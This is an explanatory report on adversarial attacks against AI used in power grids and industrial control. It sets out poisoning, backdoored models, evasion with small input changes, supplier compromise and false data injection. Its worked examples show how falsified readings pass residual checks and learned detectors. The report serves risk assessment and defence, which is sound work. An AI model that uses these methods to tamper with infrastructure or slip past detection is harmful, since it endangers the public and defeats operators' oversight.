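# Adversarial attacks on AI that controls industrial systems and critical infrastructure: how severe the risks are and how to assess them

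## Where does AI sit in the control of infrastructure?

Power grids, waterworks, railways, road signals and payment networks depend on automatic control, and their operators have begun to add artificial intelligence to it. The AI component is usually a model trained on past data to forecast demand, flag a failing machine, recommend an action or, more rarely, set a control itself. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the component give a false instruction, which is a command or recommendation that an attacker has caused and the operator would not have wanted. The harm a false instruction can do depends largely on where the component sits in the control system and what lies between its output and the machinery.

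### From sensor to operator

In a steam boiler that heats part of a city, a sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading, for example 9.6 bar, to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers or motors. The controller subtracts the reading from the set point, which is the pressure the operator wants. If the set point is 10 bar, the shortfall is 0.4 bar, and the controller uses it to compute how far to open the fuel valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. More fuel burns, the pressure rises and the sensor sends a new reading. The cycle repeats, often many times a second, and no person takes part in any single cycle.

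From a screen, operators monitor and command equipment spread over a wide area using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. It gathers readings from this boiler and others across the city, raises alarms, and sends commands such as a new set point back to the controllers. The controllers, networks and operator stations together make up an industrial control system (ICS). These systems are the largest class of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. OT also includes building management, fire control and door access systems.

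A boiler like this should also have a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It has its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve, and if the pressure passes 12 bar it cuts the fuel regardless of what the PLC is doing. This duplication is needed because the control loop cannot detect a false reading. If the first sensor sticks at 9.6 bar while the real pressure climbs, the PLC will keep the fuel flowing. That weakness is decades older than machine learning, but AI adds more places where a wrong number can enter. A model may estimate a quantity that no sensor measures, choose the set point, or determine when the boiler comes out of service for repair.

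### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into layers with the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The clearest official attempt to place AI in those layers is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

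| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supply the data that train predictive models or reveal deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
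| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (stores of past readings), manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data for performance and threats |

Predictive machine learning belongs mostly to levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text from text, belong mostly to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Most of the uses in the right-hand column inform a person. The AI agents at levels 4 and 5 can start actions on their own, but their listed task is to improve business processes, not to run equipment. Level 1 is the only level where the examples include models that might act directly on the physical process. Because CISA mixed established uses with potential ones, that entry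 doesn't show how many controllers run such models.

A component's level is also only a rough guide to its influence. A demand forecast computed on a business network at level 4 can determine which power stations run tomorrow, so an error in it can cause a valve to open at level 0. An anomaly detector inside a PLC that only lights a warning lamp does not move any equipment. The layers are also becoming less distinct. According to CISA, some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes how the meter maker Itron is adding graphics processors to its platform so that models can run at the meter. The platform supports more than 13 million devices, but that figure does not show how many run working AI models.

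### Advisory and closed-loop AI

Knowing whether a person must approve the AI's output is more useful for judging risk than knowing the level at which the AI operates. Advisory AI needs a person to accept its output before anything is done, while closed-loop AI changes a control setting without a person's approval.

A forecast shows the difference, because the same model can serve either way. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, uses two machine-learning forecasters (ERCOT, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts large flexible loads, which are big customers whose demand can vary. Both look two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The tool averages estimates from seven kinds of model, and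 a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. The forecasters are advisory, because staff read the results on an internal web page and use them to analyse what is happening in the market.

Suppose a demand forecast directly sets the output of a battery that can deliver 50 megawatts for two hours. The real evening peak runs from 18:00 to 20:00, but an attacker has altered the forecast to show it starting at 15:00. In a closed loop, the battery discharges from 15:00 to 17:00 and is empty when the real peak arrives, so other plants have to supply 50 megawatts for two hours. On a mild day, spare generation covers the gap and the result is a somewhat higher bill. On the hardest evening of the winter, with almost no spare generation left, the same error might force the grid operator to cut customers off.

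A dispatcher who reads the forecast first can compare it with yesterday's demand curve, the weather report and their experience of evening demand, and may well reject a peak at 15:00. But if the dispatcher accepts the forecast, the battery will be as empty at 18:00 as it would have been without the check. Human review makes a false output less likely to become a command but does little to reduce the severity if it does.

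That probability can also change over time. CISA warns that reliance on AI can reduce oversight and erode the manual skills that staff need when the system fails. A dispatcher who has accepted many good forecasts has little reason to study the next one, and a tool whose advice people always follow is effectively closed-loop. In actual closed loops, problems can escalate so quickly that operators don't notice them in time.

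Stewart and colleagues describe hybrid designs that fall in between, in which a neural network proposes a control action and a physics-based check verifies it. The check would stop a command that pushed voltage out of range, but it would probably allow the battery to discharge three hours early, because that violates neither the laws of physics nor the equipment's limits.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing based on research by Tim Roxey with a working group of control-system suppliers at the International Society of Automation, rules out generative AI for autonomous control in high-consequence systems. The briefing, which is not an official position of the society, allows such AI where a human "command broker" makes the final decision. It argues that generative models can't be tested exhaustively because they can give different answers to the same or similar inputs,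 whereas engineers can mostly verify simpler machine-learning algorithms. The rule is a sensible protection against erratic behaviour but a weaker one against attack, because an altered input that causes an error in a deterministic model will cause the same error every time.

### What operators run today

AI use is better documented publicly in the power sector than in other sectors, and most of the documented uses are advisory. The newest trade article, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), lists setting maintenance priorities and forecasting demand among the applications, and says utilities have not gone further because the outputs are uneven or cannot be audited. Stewart and colleagues describe two other examples. California's grid operator has been piloting an assistant that reads outage reports and summarises their effect on the grid, and Southern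 California Edison has given its telecommunications network engineers a chatbot that draws on manuals and live data. The chatbot is a language model fairly close to operations, although it only answers questions. In May 2026 Air Space Intelligence (2026) announced that National Grid, which serves more than 20 million people in New York and Massachusetts, would use its software for planning, outage detection and energy storage. The company promises "actionable recommendations", which again means advice, and a vendor's announcement does not prove that the software is in daily use.

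Cases where AI acts are fewer and harder to confirm. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation, but they describe Entergy Louisiana's system as a successful closed loop. It uses AI to process smart-meter data and reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. They take these figures from a trade article. They also credit the system with predicting which transformers are close to failure so that crews can replace them, which is advisory work, and they don't distinguish switching by the learned model from switching by ordinary automation. In their account of wildfire monitoring in California, a model that flags high fire risk near a line can trigger corrective action such as cutting the line's power, but it is unclear how often this happens without a person's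 approval.

The clearest examples of closed-loop AI are on the customer's side of the meter. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes two applications that have started to come online in recent years. One automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and the other shifts electricity use to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until evening. Thousands of buildings controlled by the same software make up a sizeable load that no dispatcher approves hour by hour.

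Researchers are working on further uses of AI in grid operations. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing Amazon's AI tools in a laboratory control centre, with the stated aim of augmenting human oversight. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that several of the 278 research projects the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 concern grid operations. None of this research shows AI controlling a grid.

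The best survey for water and finance, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), is two years old. It searched US agency reports and academic reviews for AI uses in three sectors. In water it found no current or near-term examples in either OT or IT, but it relied on documents from the environmental regulator that were dated and short on detail, so the lack of examples reflects the limits of those documents at least as much as actual practice. In finance it found uses such as fraud detection but none in OT, which is unsurprising because the sector deals in records and payments. It found no explicit case of generative AI in OT in any of the three sectors.

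Driverless metro lines and adaptive traffic signals act every day without a person's approval, but much of that automation is conventional logic that engineers wrote by hand rather than machine learning. CISA treats systems that automate the flow of vehicle traffic as operational technology (OT), so the distinction between advice and control applies to them too.

Nobody outside these industries can say how common these uses are. Crichton and colleagues could not establish how many organisations in the financial, energy and water sectors use AI or for what purposes, and often could not tell whether a use that an agency had listed was already in place, planned or only possible. In April 2026 Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were still asking industry for its "current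 and emerging use cases". The gaps may well be worst among the least regulated operators. Many smaller US utilities face less regulation than the large ones and have adopted cloud services quickly, and Stewart and colleagues think they have probably adopted AI quickly too. These utilities also tend to buy products with AI models already built in.

### Risk, and three routes to the same harm

CISA takes its definition of risk from NIST: a composite of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. In its simplest form,

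risk = likelihood × severity

where severity means how bad the consequence is if the event occurs, apart from how likely it is. The supplier briefing splits the same idea into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat and vulnerability (someone who wants to attack, and a weakness that lets them) together make up the likelihood.

To apply this formula to the battery with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a false forecast gets through, and that an empty battery at the peak costs $2 million. In a closed loop, the risk is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000 a year. If a dispatcher would accept only one false forecast in five, the risk falls to $20,000. A third system with a 0.05% yearly chance of a $200 million blackout also has a risk of $100,000 a year, but a utility that could absorb a $2 million loss might not survive a $200 million one. The product hides that difference,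 so it is better to keep likelihood and severity separate until the end of an assessment. Multiplying averages also assumes that the two are unrelated, but an attacker, unlike a random fault, can wait for the coldest evening of the year, when a failure would do the most damage.

The same empty battery can have three causes, each in a separate category of CISA's cross-sector risk analysis, as summarised in IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*. In an attack on AI, someone alters the forecasting model's inputs or training data so that it predicts the peak at the wrong time. In an attack that uses AI, someone breaks into the utility's network with help from a language model and commands the battery directly, which can happen even if the utility uses no AI. In an AI failure, the forecast is wrong without any attack, for example because the weather is unlike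 anything in the training data. The first two categories can overlap, since an attacker may use AI to work out which false inputs will cause a model to make errors.

Failures without an attacker also help in assessing attacks, because they show how far a wrong output spreads before anyone stops it. ERCOT's real-time market provides an example from before AI took over any of the work. ERCOT reports that most of the market's pricing anomalies came from erroneous data fed into the program that dispatches generators, and that some issues could go undetected for more than six months under the existing rule-based checks. It is now developing a machine-learning detector to catch them sooner. Failure can also arise between systems that each work as designed. In thousands of power grid simulations, RAND researchers found that overall performance began to decline as more of the grid's operators gained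 AI, because those without it struggled to interpret and respond to the others' unexpected actions.

Investigators need a record of the model's inputs and outputs to tell afterwards whether an incident was an attack or a failure. Many operators appear to lack one. An expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Such a utility could record an attack on its forecasts as ordinary model error, which would make any count of past attacks too low.

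## How can an attacker make an AI component give a false instruction?

An attacker who wants the battery forecast to show the evening peak at 15:00 can interfere at four points. They can corrupt the records the model learns from, change the finished model on its way to the utility, alter the readings and weather data used for each day's forecast, or break into the computer that runs the model and rewrite the forecast itself. These routes differ in the access and knowledge they require, what the operator would notice, and how long the error lasts.

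*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that NIST published as AI 100-2, is the usual reference for the vocabulary. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. Producing a false instruction requires an integrity attack, which makes the model give an output that suits the attacker. An availability attack makes the model useless or slow, which can also cause damage if a controller is waiting for the output. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. This doesn't move any equipment, but the attacker can use the information in a later integrity attack.

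### Training data

Poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The battery forecaster is trained on several years of demand and weather records, so the attacker has to insert or change some of those records before the utility trains its next model. The attacker needs write access to the stored records, or to a meter or data supplier that provides them, and a rough idea of how the utility uses them.

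Some models also learn from labels, such as "healthy" or "failing" beside each vibration trace from a pump. Companies often hire outside firms to do the labelling, and *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists those firms as a way in for attackers. A demand forecaster needs no labelling firm, because it learns by comparing its forecasts with the demand that meters later record. Anyone who can falsify the meter data therefore controls both the forecaster's inputs and the correct answers it learns from.

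Engineers usually notice poisoning that makes the model worse overall when they test it on clean records before installing it. Targeted poisoning, which aims at a few chosen cases, is much harder to spot. Suppose the model's error triples on the five coldest days of the year and stays the same on the other 360. The average error over the year rises by less than 3%, which an engineer could easily attribute to a hard winter, but an empty battery does the most harm on those five days.

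Detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like have a related weakness. If an intruder is already on the network during training, the detector may learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal. Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning attacks on these network anomaly detectors and trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms.

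Poisoning a public dataset can be cheap. Carroll's *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* cites research by Nicholas Carlini in which altering 0.01% of a dataset cost as little as $60. That research concerned very large web datasets, so the figure is weak evidence of what it would cost to poison a utility's private demand records. It is more relevant to the language and vision models that utilities buy ready-made, since developers train many of those on web data.

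A poisoned model stays wrong until somebody trains a new one on clean records. Retraining reproduces the error if the false records are still in the stored data. Retraining every month on the latest two years of data eventually excludes the old false records, but it also gives the attacker a new chance each month to add more.

### The model and its suppliers

A trained model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and software that prepares its inputs and formats its outputs. An attacker who can change that file doesn't need to alter the training data. The attacker might change it at the company that trained the model, in a public library of models, or on the utility's own server. If the utility hired another firm to train the model, someone there could also make the change during training by altering the code.

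In federated learning, organisations jointly train a model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends only its changes to the weights to a central server, which combines them. A single dishonest participant can send changes that corrupt the shared model. Vassilev and colleagues find that attacks that directly alter a model's weights are most common in federated learning and in supply chains.

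The most worrying kind of tampering is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If f is the unaltered model, g the altered one and t the trigger, then g(x) = f(x) for ordinary inputs, but g produces the attacker's chosen output for an input that contains t. To plant and use a backdoor by poisoning, the attacker has to corrupt the training data and later get the trigger into the live data. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature needs both. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as a temperature below some value, would remove the second requirement, but the timing of the attack would then depend on the weather.

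The model appears to work normally until it receives the trigger. Testing is unlikely to help much, because nobody can try every input. A model that takes 24 hourly readings, each at one of ten levels, has 10^24 possible inputs. Comparing the installed file with the supplier's original would reveal a change made after delivery, but not one made before the supplier shipped the model.

Backdoors in models also survive the usual clean-up after an intrusion. Companies typically reset passwords and restart machines, and MITRE lists manipulated models among the things intruders leave behind to survive these steps. The backdoor remains until someone replaces the model, and a replacement from the same supplier may have the same backdoor. Smaller utilities tend to buy products with models already built in, so many may not know which model they would have to replace.

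### Live inputs

Evasion leaves the model alone and alters what goes into it. Write x for the true input, for example the last day's readings, and f(x) for the model's output. The attacker looks for a change d such that

‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) = the wrong output.

Here ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest change the attacker thinks will go unnoticed. Size is often measured as the largest change to any single reading or as the overall distance between the true and altered inputs. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong output and untargeted if any wrong output will do. Almost any change in the input moves a forecast a little, so for forecasts the attacker wants f(x + d) to differ from f(x) by enough to cause harm, for instance by moving the predicted peak three hours.

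*QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for a model that predicts whether grid voltage will recover in the first seconds after a disturbance. The paper shows how the change passes through one layer of such a model. The layer multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results and applies a function to the total. Altering the readings shifts that total by the sum of (weight × change).

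An attacker can change a model's output by making small changes to many of its inputs. Suppose a model adds up 200 scaled readings, each multiplied by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and reports "unstable" when the total is above zero. The attacker can change each reading by at most 0.02. If they raise every reading with a positive weight and lower every reading with a negative one, the total rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2. Random sensor errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.014. A model that has coped well with noisy sensors for years can therefore still fail against an attacker.

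The attack also depends on how many readings the attacker can change. In the same sum, an attacker who controls five of the 200 readings can move the total by at most 0.005 within the same limit. To move it by 0.2, they would have to change each of the five by 0.8, forty times the limit, and even a simple range check might catch that. Real neural networks are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like such a sum when the changes are small. An attacker who can calculate how the output responds to each input can therefore work out whether to raise or lower it.

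During an evasion attack, the operator would see readings that each look normal and a wrong output. The model's error ends when the false inputs end, so the next forecast may be accurate. The physical consequences can last longer, since the battery stays empty until something recharges it. If the utility stores the false readings and later trains a model on them, a brief evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack, even if the attacker didn't plan it.

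An attacker can alter a language model's input by planting text in a document, which is called prompt injection. The bound on d is much less meaningful for text because there is no agreed way to measure the size of a change in wording.

### What the attacker has to know

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. This assumption is rarely realistic, but it lets a defender test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the weights, or data similar to the training data.

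Researchers disagree about how practical black-box attacks are. Vassilev and colleagues call them the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have, and report that recent methods usually take fewer than 1,000 queries. Li and colleagues exclude black-box attacks from their study, arguing that making so many queries takes a lot of resources and is easy to detect in critical infrastructure. They consider grey-box attacks the practical case.

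Both positions make sense, but for different systems. An attacker may be able to send 1,000 queries in minutes to a model that a cloud company offers to paying customers. Querying a model in a control room means altering its real inputs and waiting for it to run. If it runs every five minutes, 1,000 queries would take about three and a half days of continuous tampering. For a forecast that runs once a day, they would take almost three years. Li and colleagues' position therefore seems more accurate for most models inside a plant.

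An attacker can avoid the queries by training a substitute model on similar data, finding inputs that fool it, and trying the same inputs on the real target. This works surprisingly often, apparently because models trained for the same task tend to divide up their inputs in similar ways. MITRE points out that defenders have trouble countering this preparation because some of it takes place offline. A patient intruder also has time to learn about the model and the grid together, because grid monitoring runs continuously over long periods, according to Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, a task force report for the IEEE Power & Energy Society.

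### Why methods from image recognition do not carry over directly

Much of the research on evasion began with images, which are unusually easy to attack. An attacker can change any pixel slightly, regardless of its neighbours, and still have a valid image. The attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong answer and a person looking at the image doesn't notice the change.

Readings from a physical system depend on one another. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a substation on one line and, ignoring small losses, 60 leave on a second line and 40 on a third. If an attacker changes the reading of 60 to 55, 5 megawatts are unaccounted for. Grid operators run software that checks for such contradictions. It estimates the state of the grid that best fits all the readings, calculates what the readings should be in that state, and raises an alarm if the difference between the received and calculated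 readings, called the residual, exceeds a threshold.

So the attacker's problem has more conditions than it does with a picture:

- the change stays within the bound, ‖d‖ ≤ ε;
- the model gives the wrong output for x + d;
- the residual of x + d stays below the alarm threshold;
- the altered readings still lead to the physical effect that the attacker wants.

Zografopoulos and colleagues compare the effects of the same standard image attack on a picture classifier and on a model that detects falsified grid readings. As the change to the input grows, the attack soon fools the picture classifier, while the picture hardly looks different. The attack rarely fools the grid model, the residual climbs steadily, and the conventional check raises an alarm before the attack becomes effective.

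That result concerns one simple method, and researchers have since adapted a more powerful one. They start with false data injection, a set of falsified readings consistent enough to pass the residual check, and add a further change to get past the learned detector as well. This extra change makes the last condition on the list harder to meet. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a measure of how much of the original attack survives the change, with a value near one meaning nearly all of it. Attacks that fool the detector more often generally score lower, so the attacker has to accept a smaller effect on the grid in return for a better chance of going undetected.

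Attacks in computer security face similar limits, because an altered data packet must still be valid. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network defences in which attack methods designed for images produced inputs that could not exist. In both studies, the researchers then built methods that respected the constraints and worked. Physical laws probably also make attacks harder and weaker without ruling them out.

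How much protection physical laws give depends on the model's job. Conservation of energy links the power flows at a substation at any given moment, but no such law links tonight's temperature forecast to tomorrow evening's demand. An attacker who changes the forecast from −3 °C to −8 °C therefore breaks no physical law, and only a comparison with another weather service would reveal the change. Cameras that inspect power lines or monitor roads take ordinary pictures, so attacks developed for image models do apply to them, but a mark on a real object has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light.

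### The host computer and the output channel

The remaining route is ordinary intrusion. An attacker who controls the computer that runs the model, or the link that carries its output to a controller, can replace the output with whatever they like. This requires a stolen password or a software flaw, and enough understanding of the plant to know which command would do harm, but no knowledge of machine learning.

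The operator may see the replaced forecast in the usual place and format, with no sign of tampering. If a separate system keeps the model's original outputs, a comparison would expose the substitution, but many utilities appear to have no such record. The attacker can keep replacing forecasts until someone removes them from the network, after which the model works as well as before.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attacks on the data, the model and its inputs, for both predictive and generative AI. They deliberately leave attacks on the host platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Theirs is a good guide to the mechanisms but wasn't written with control systems in mind. It lists images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables as the most common data types in the research, with no separate entry for streams of readings from a plant. Vassilev and colleagues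 also don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

MITRE's ATLAS covers the whole attack, so it includes more of the ordinary intrusion. Its 16 tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, from reconnaissance through stealing credentials to the final impact. Under each tactic it lists techniques and grades their maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realised. Evasion and supply-chain compromise through data or models are graded "realised", and poisoning a model's weights is graded "demonstrated". These grades cover AI of every kind, so a top grade does not mean that anyone has used the technique against a power station. ATLAS defines impact in terms of AI systems, data and business or operational processes, and an assessor cannot tell from an entry whether the result would be a wrong invoice or an open valve.

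Recent additions have moved the catalogue further towards office software. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project begun in 2024 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and expanded coverage of language models and AI agents. The first attacks the project prepared for defenders to rehearse were prompt injections against company chatbots. Five of the 16 contributing organisations are banks, and several sell security products. Siemens, which makes industrial controllers, took part, but no electricity, water or rail operator did.

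MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers the controllers themselves in a separate branch for industrial control systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes an October 2026 release that put its new AI techniques in the branch for business networks, while the industrial branch gained techniques for running malicious commands and communicating with compromised equipment. *Defending OT with ATT&CK*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, combines techniques from several branches for organisations whose business and control networks are connected. Someone assessing the battery would still have to combine ATLAS for the false forecast, ATT&CK for the network around it, and an engineer's knowledge of the grid for what happens when the battery is empty.

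### Why attack the model at all?

A sceptic can object that most of these attacks on the model are unnecessary. An attacker who can alter sensor readings can deceive the controller and the operator directly, and one with access to the host can send the command without involving the model. Attacking the model adds work and might fail.

The behaviour of real attackers partly supports the sceptic. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, using simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation methods in the research literature. However, the sample would not include highly successful attacks, because those would have made the detector confident in a wrong answer.

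When a boiler's sensors, controller and model are all on one protected network, a false pressure reading makes the controller respond wrongly with or without the model. Research on evasion attacks therefore adds little to an assessment of that boiler, and it is more useful to focus on the network and the safety shut-off.

The argument is weaker where the input comes from outside the protected network. Zografopoulos and colleagues list weather feeds, data from customers' equipment and cloud services among the inputs to electricity price forecasts. Someone who tampers with a weather feed cannot command a battery directly, but may distort the forecast and so change the commands the battery receives. The sceptic is right that very false weather data would also mislead a simple formula with no AI in it. Knowledge of the model starts to matter when the changes have to be small enough to escape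 notice, as in the example of the sum over 200 readings.

It also fails when the attacker has to get past the model. An intruder who is already falsifying grid readings may face a learned detector built to catch false readings, and must then evade it or stop. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe attacks in this situation that satisfy both the physical checks and the detector.

A shared supplier changes the risk calculation most. Suppose forty utilities use the same forecasting model, and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one of them and a 2% chance of inserting a backdoor into the supplier's next update. Attacking each utility separately would compromise four on average, while attacking the supplier would compromise an average of 0.8. But the supplier attack has a 2% chance of compromising all forty at once, whereas the chance that forty independent break-ins all succeed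 is 1 in 10^40. A grid can usually cover for one or two empty batteries but might not cover for forty on the same evening. This is a common-cause failure, in which one attack defeats several safeguards assumed to be independent.

Tampering with any other shared software could have the same reach. One difference is that a backdoor in a model's weights need not contain any malicious program for a scanner to find. It consists of numbers among millions of others, and the false forecast it eventually produces can pass for an ordinary error.

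## What have tests on power grids and industrial plants shown?

Researchers have tested attacks on power grids since at least 2009, mostly in computer simulations, and have more recently tested attacks on a small plant built for experiments. The earliest tests involved no machine learning and targeted the ordinary software that checks a grid's meter readings for contradictions. Any false values that get past this check also reach AI components that take their inputs from the software. Later tests attacked learned models directly, including price forecasters, a model for assessing voltage stability, and intrusion detectors.

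### False data injection

In a 2009 conference paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter introduced false data injection, in which an attacker falsifies readings so that they still pass the residual check. They gave a fuller account in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011).

A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it calculates the rest. Let x be the list of quantities that describe the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each substation (how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind a reference point). Let z be the meter readings and e the meters' errors. In the simplified linear model that engineers sometimes use because it is quick to solve,

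z = Hx + e

where H is a matrix that depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. Multiplying H by a state gives the readings that perfect meters would show in that state. In this notation the residual is z − Hx̂, where x̂ is the state that best fits the actual readings once the software has given more weight to the more accurate meters.

Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state. The readings become z + Hc = H(x + c) + e, which is exactly what the meters would show if the true state were x + c. The best-fitting state moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

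(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the residual before the attack, so if the true readings passed the check, the false ones also pass, however large c is.

The simplest example is one line carrying 100 megawatts without losses, with a meter at each end. The state is a single number, the flow, which both meters should show. If the attacker changes one reading to 120, the software estimates a flow of 110, the residuals are +10 and −10, and an alarm sounds. If the attacker changes both readings to 120, the software estimates 120, the residuals are zero, and no alarm sounds. The operator then sees a flow 20 megawatts higher than the real one.

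A third meter that the attacker can't reach would still read 100. The estimate would be about 113, with residuals of about +7, +7 and −13, so the alarm would sound. But the largest residual would come from the accurate meter. A common way to clean up bad data is to discard the reading with the largest residual and recalculate, which in this case would leave two false readings that agree with each other. Power engineers have known for decades that bad readings can agree like this, and they developed more elaborate methods for finding them. Liu and colleagues point out that those methods still rely on the same residual test to decide whether anything is wrong.

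The third meter is therefore much more useful if the operator knows that it is protected. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic" measurements is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Basic measurements are a smallest set of readings from which the whole state can be calculated. The attacker can't add anything to a protected reading, so Hc must be zero at every protected meter. If those meters determine the state on their own, c must also be zero, which means there is no attack. One protected meter is enough for the single line, but a grid with 300 state variables needs 300. An independent measurement of a state variable can replace one protected meter.

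### How much the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five standard simulated grids, the largest with 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and 1,122 meters. In most cases, the attacker needed to control only 10 meters to insert a chosen error into one state variable. Few meters are needed because each reading depends only on nearby conditions, so a false value at one bus requires matching changes only around it.

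An attacker who can't choose which meters to control may need far more. Liu and colleagues prove that an undetectable falsification always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of state variables. This threshold is 1 for the single line with two meters, so the attacker needs both, and about 820 for the 300-bus grid. An attacker with 800 badly placed meters might therefore have no undetectable attack, even though ten well-placed ones can be enough. The location of the protected meters is as important as their number.

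The attacker also has to know H, which changes whenever a crew takes a line out for maintenance or equipment fails. The current version is normally available only in the control centre. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations. Liu and colleagues consider both requirements difficult to meet, and add that experienced operators may notice something odd even if the software does not detect it.

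Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Margossian, Sayed and colleagues (2019), in *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation*, showed on a 14-bus example that knowing one section of the grid can be enough for an attack. Teixeira, Dán and Sandberg (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested then-current control-centre software on an example network with 14 substations and 27 buses. They warn that the software's bad-data checks may catch basic attacks but fail against an intelligent attacker. Their experiment is more realistic than one using only textbook equations, although the software was not connected to a real grid.

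The residual doesn't have to stay exactly the same either. Meters are never perfect, so the threshold allows for some error, and an attacker can use that allowance to add a further error. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, this extra error distorted the estimates more on large grids than on small ones. But the linear model becomes less accurate as grids grow, so false readings calculated from it may have less effect on a large real grid.

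### From a false estimate to an overloaded line

A wrong estimate causes damage only if it leads a person or system to take a harmful action. The process usually considered is dispatch, which sets how much each generator produces. An attacker can falsify readings so that demand appears to move from one part of the grid to another while the total stays the same. The dispatch software then adjusts the generators to match the false demand. In earlier simulations, this could push more power through a line than it can safely carry.

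Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause Physical Consequences*, repeated the attack with a more realistic version of dispatch and got a very different result. Modern grids typically follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits if any one line, transformer or generator fails. Suppose two identical lines supply a town and each can carry 100 megawatts. Under N-1, the operator sends no more than 100 megawatts through the pair, or 50 on each, so that either line could carry the whole load alone. If false readings cause the operator to send 120 megawatts, each line carries 60 and neither overloads. A line overloads only if the other fails while the false readings are in effect, because it then has to carry all 120.

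Chu and colleagues tested this on an invented grid of 2,000 buses modelled on Texas. The attacker knew the grid's layout, its demand, and the costs and limits of its generators, but assumed the simple kind of dispatch. At the hour of peak demand, the attacker chose a transformer loaded to 77% of its limit. The attacker calculated that false readings of every size tested would overload the transformer, but the real flow through it didn't change.

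The reason is that the two versions of dispatch loaded the transformer differently. The false readings made it look less busy than it was. Under simple dispatch, the transformer would already have been at its limit, so the software would have used the apparent spare capacity to send more power through it. Under the realistic version, other constraints had already kept the flow well below the limit, so the apparent extra capacity was of no use. Results were similar for all five of the grid's most heavily loaded branches.

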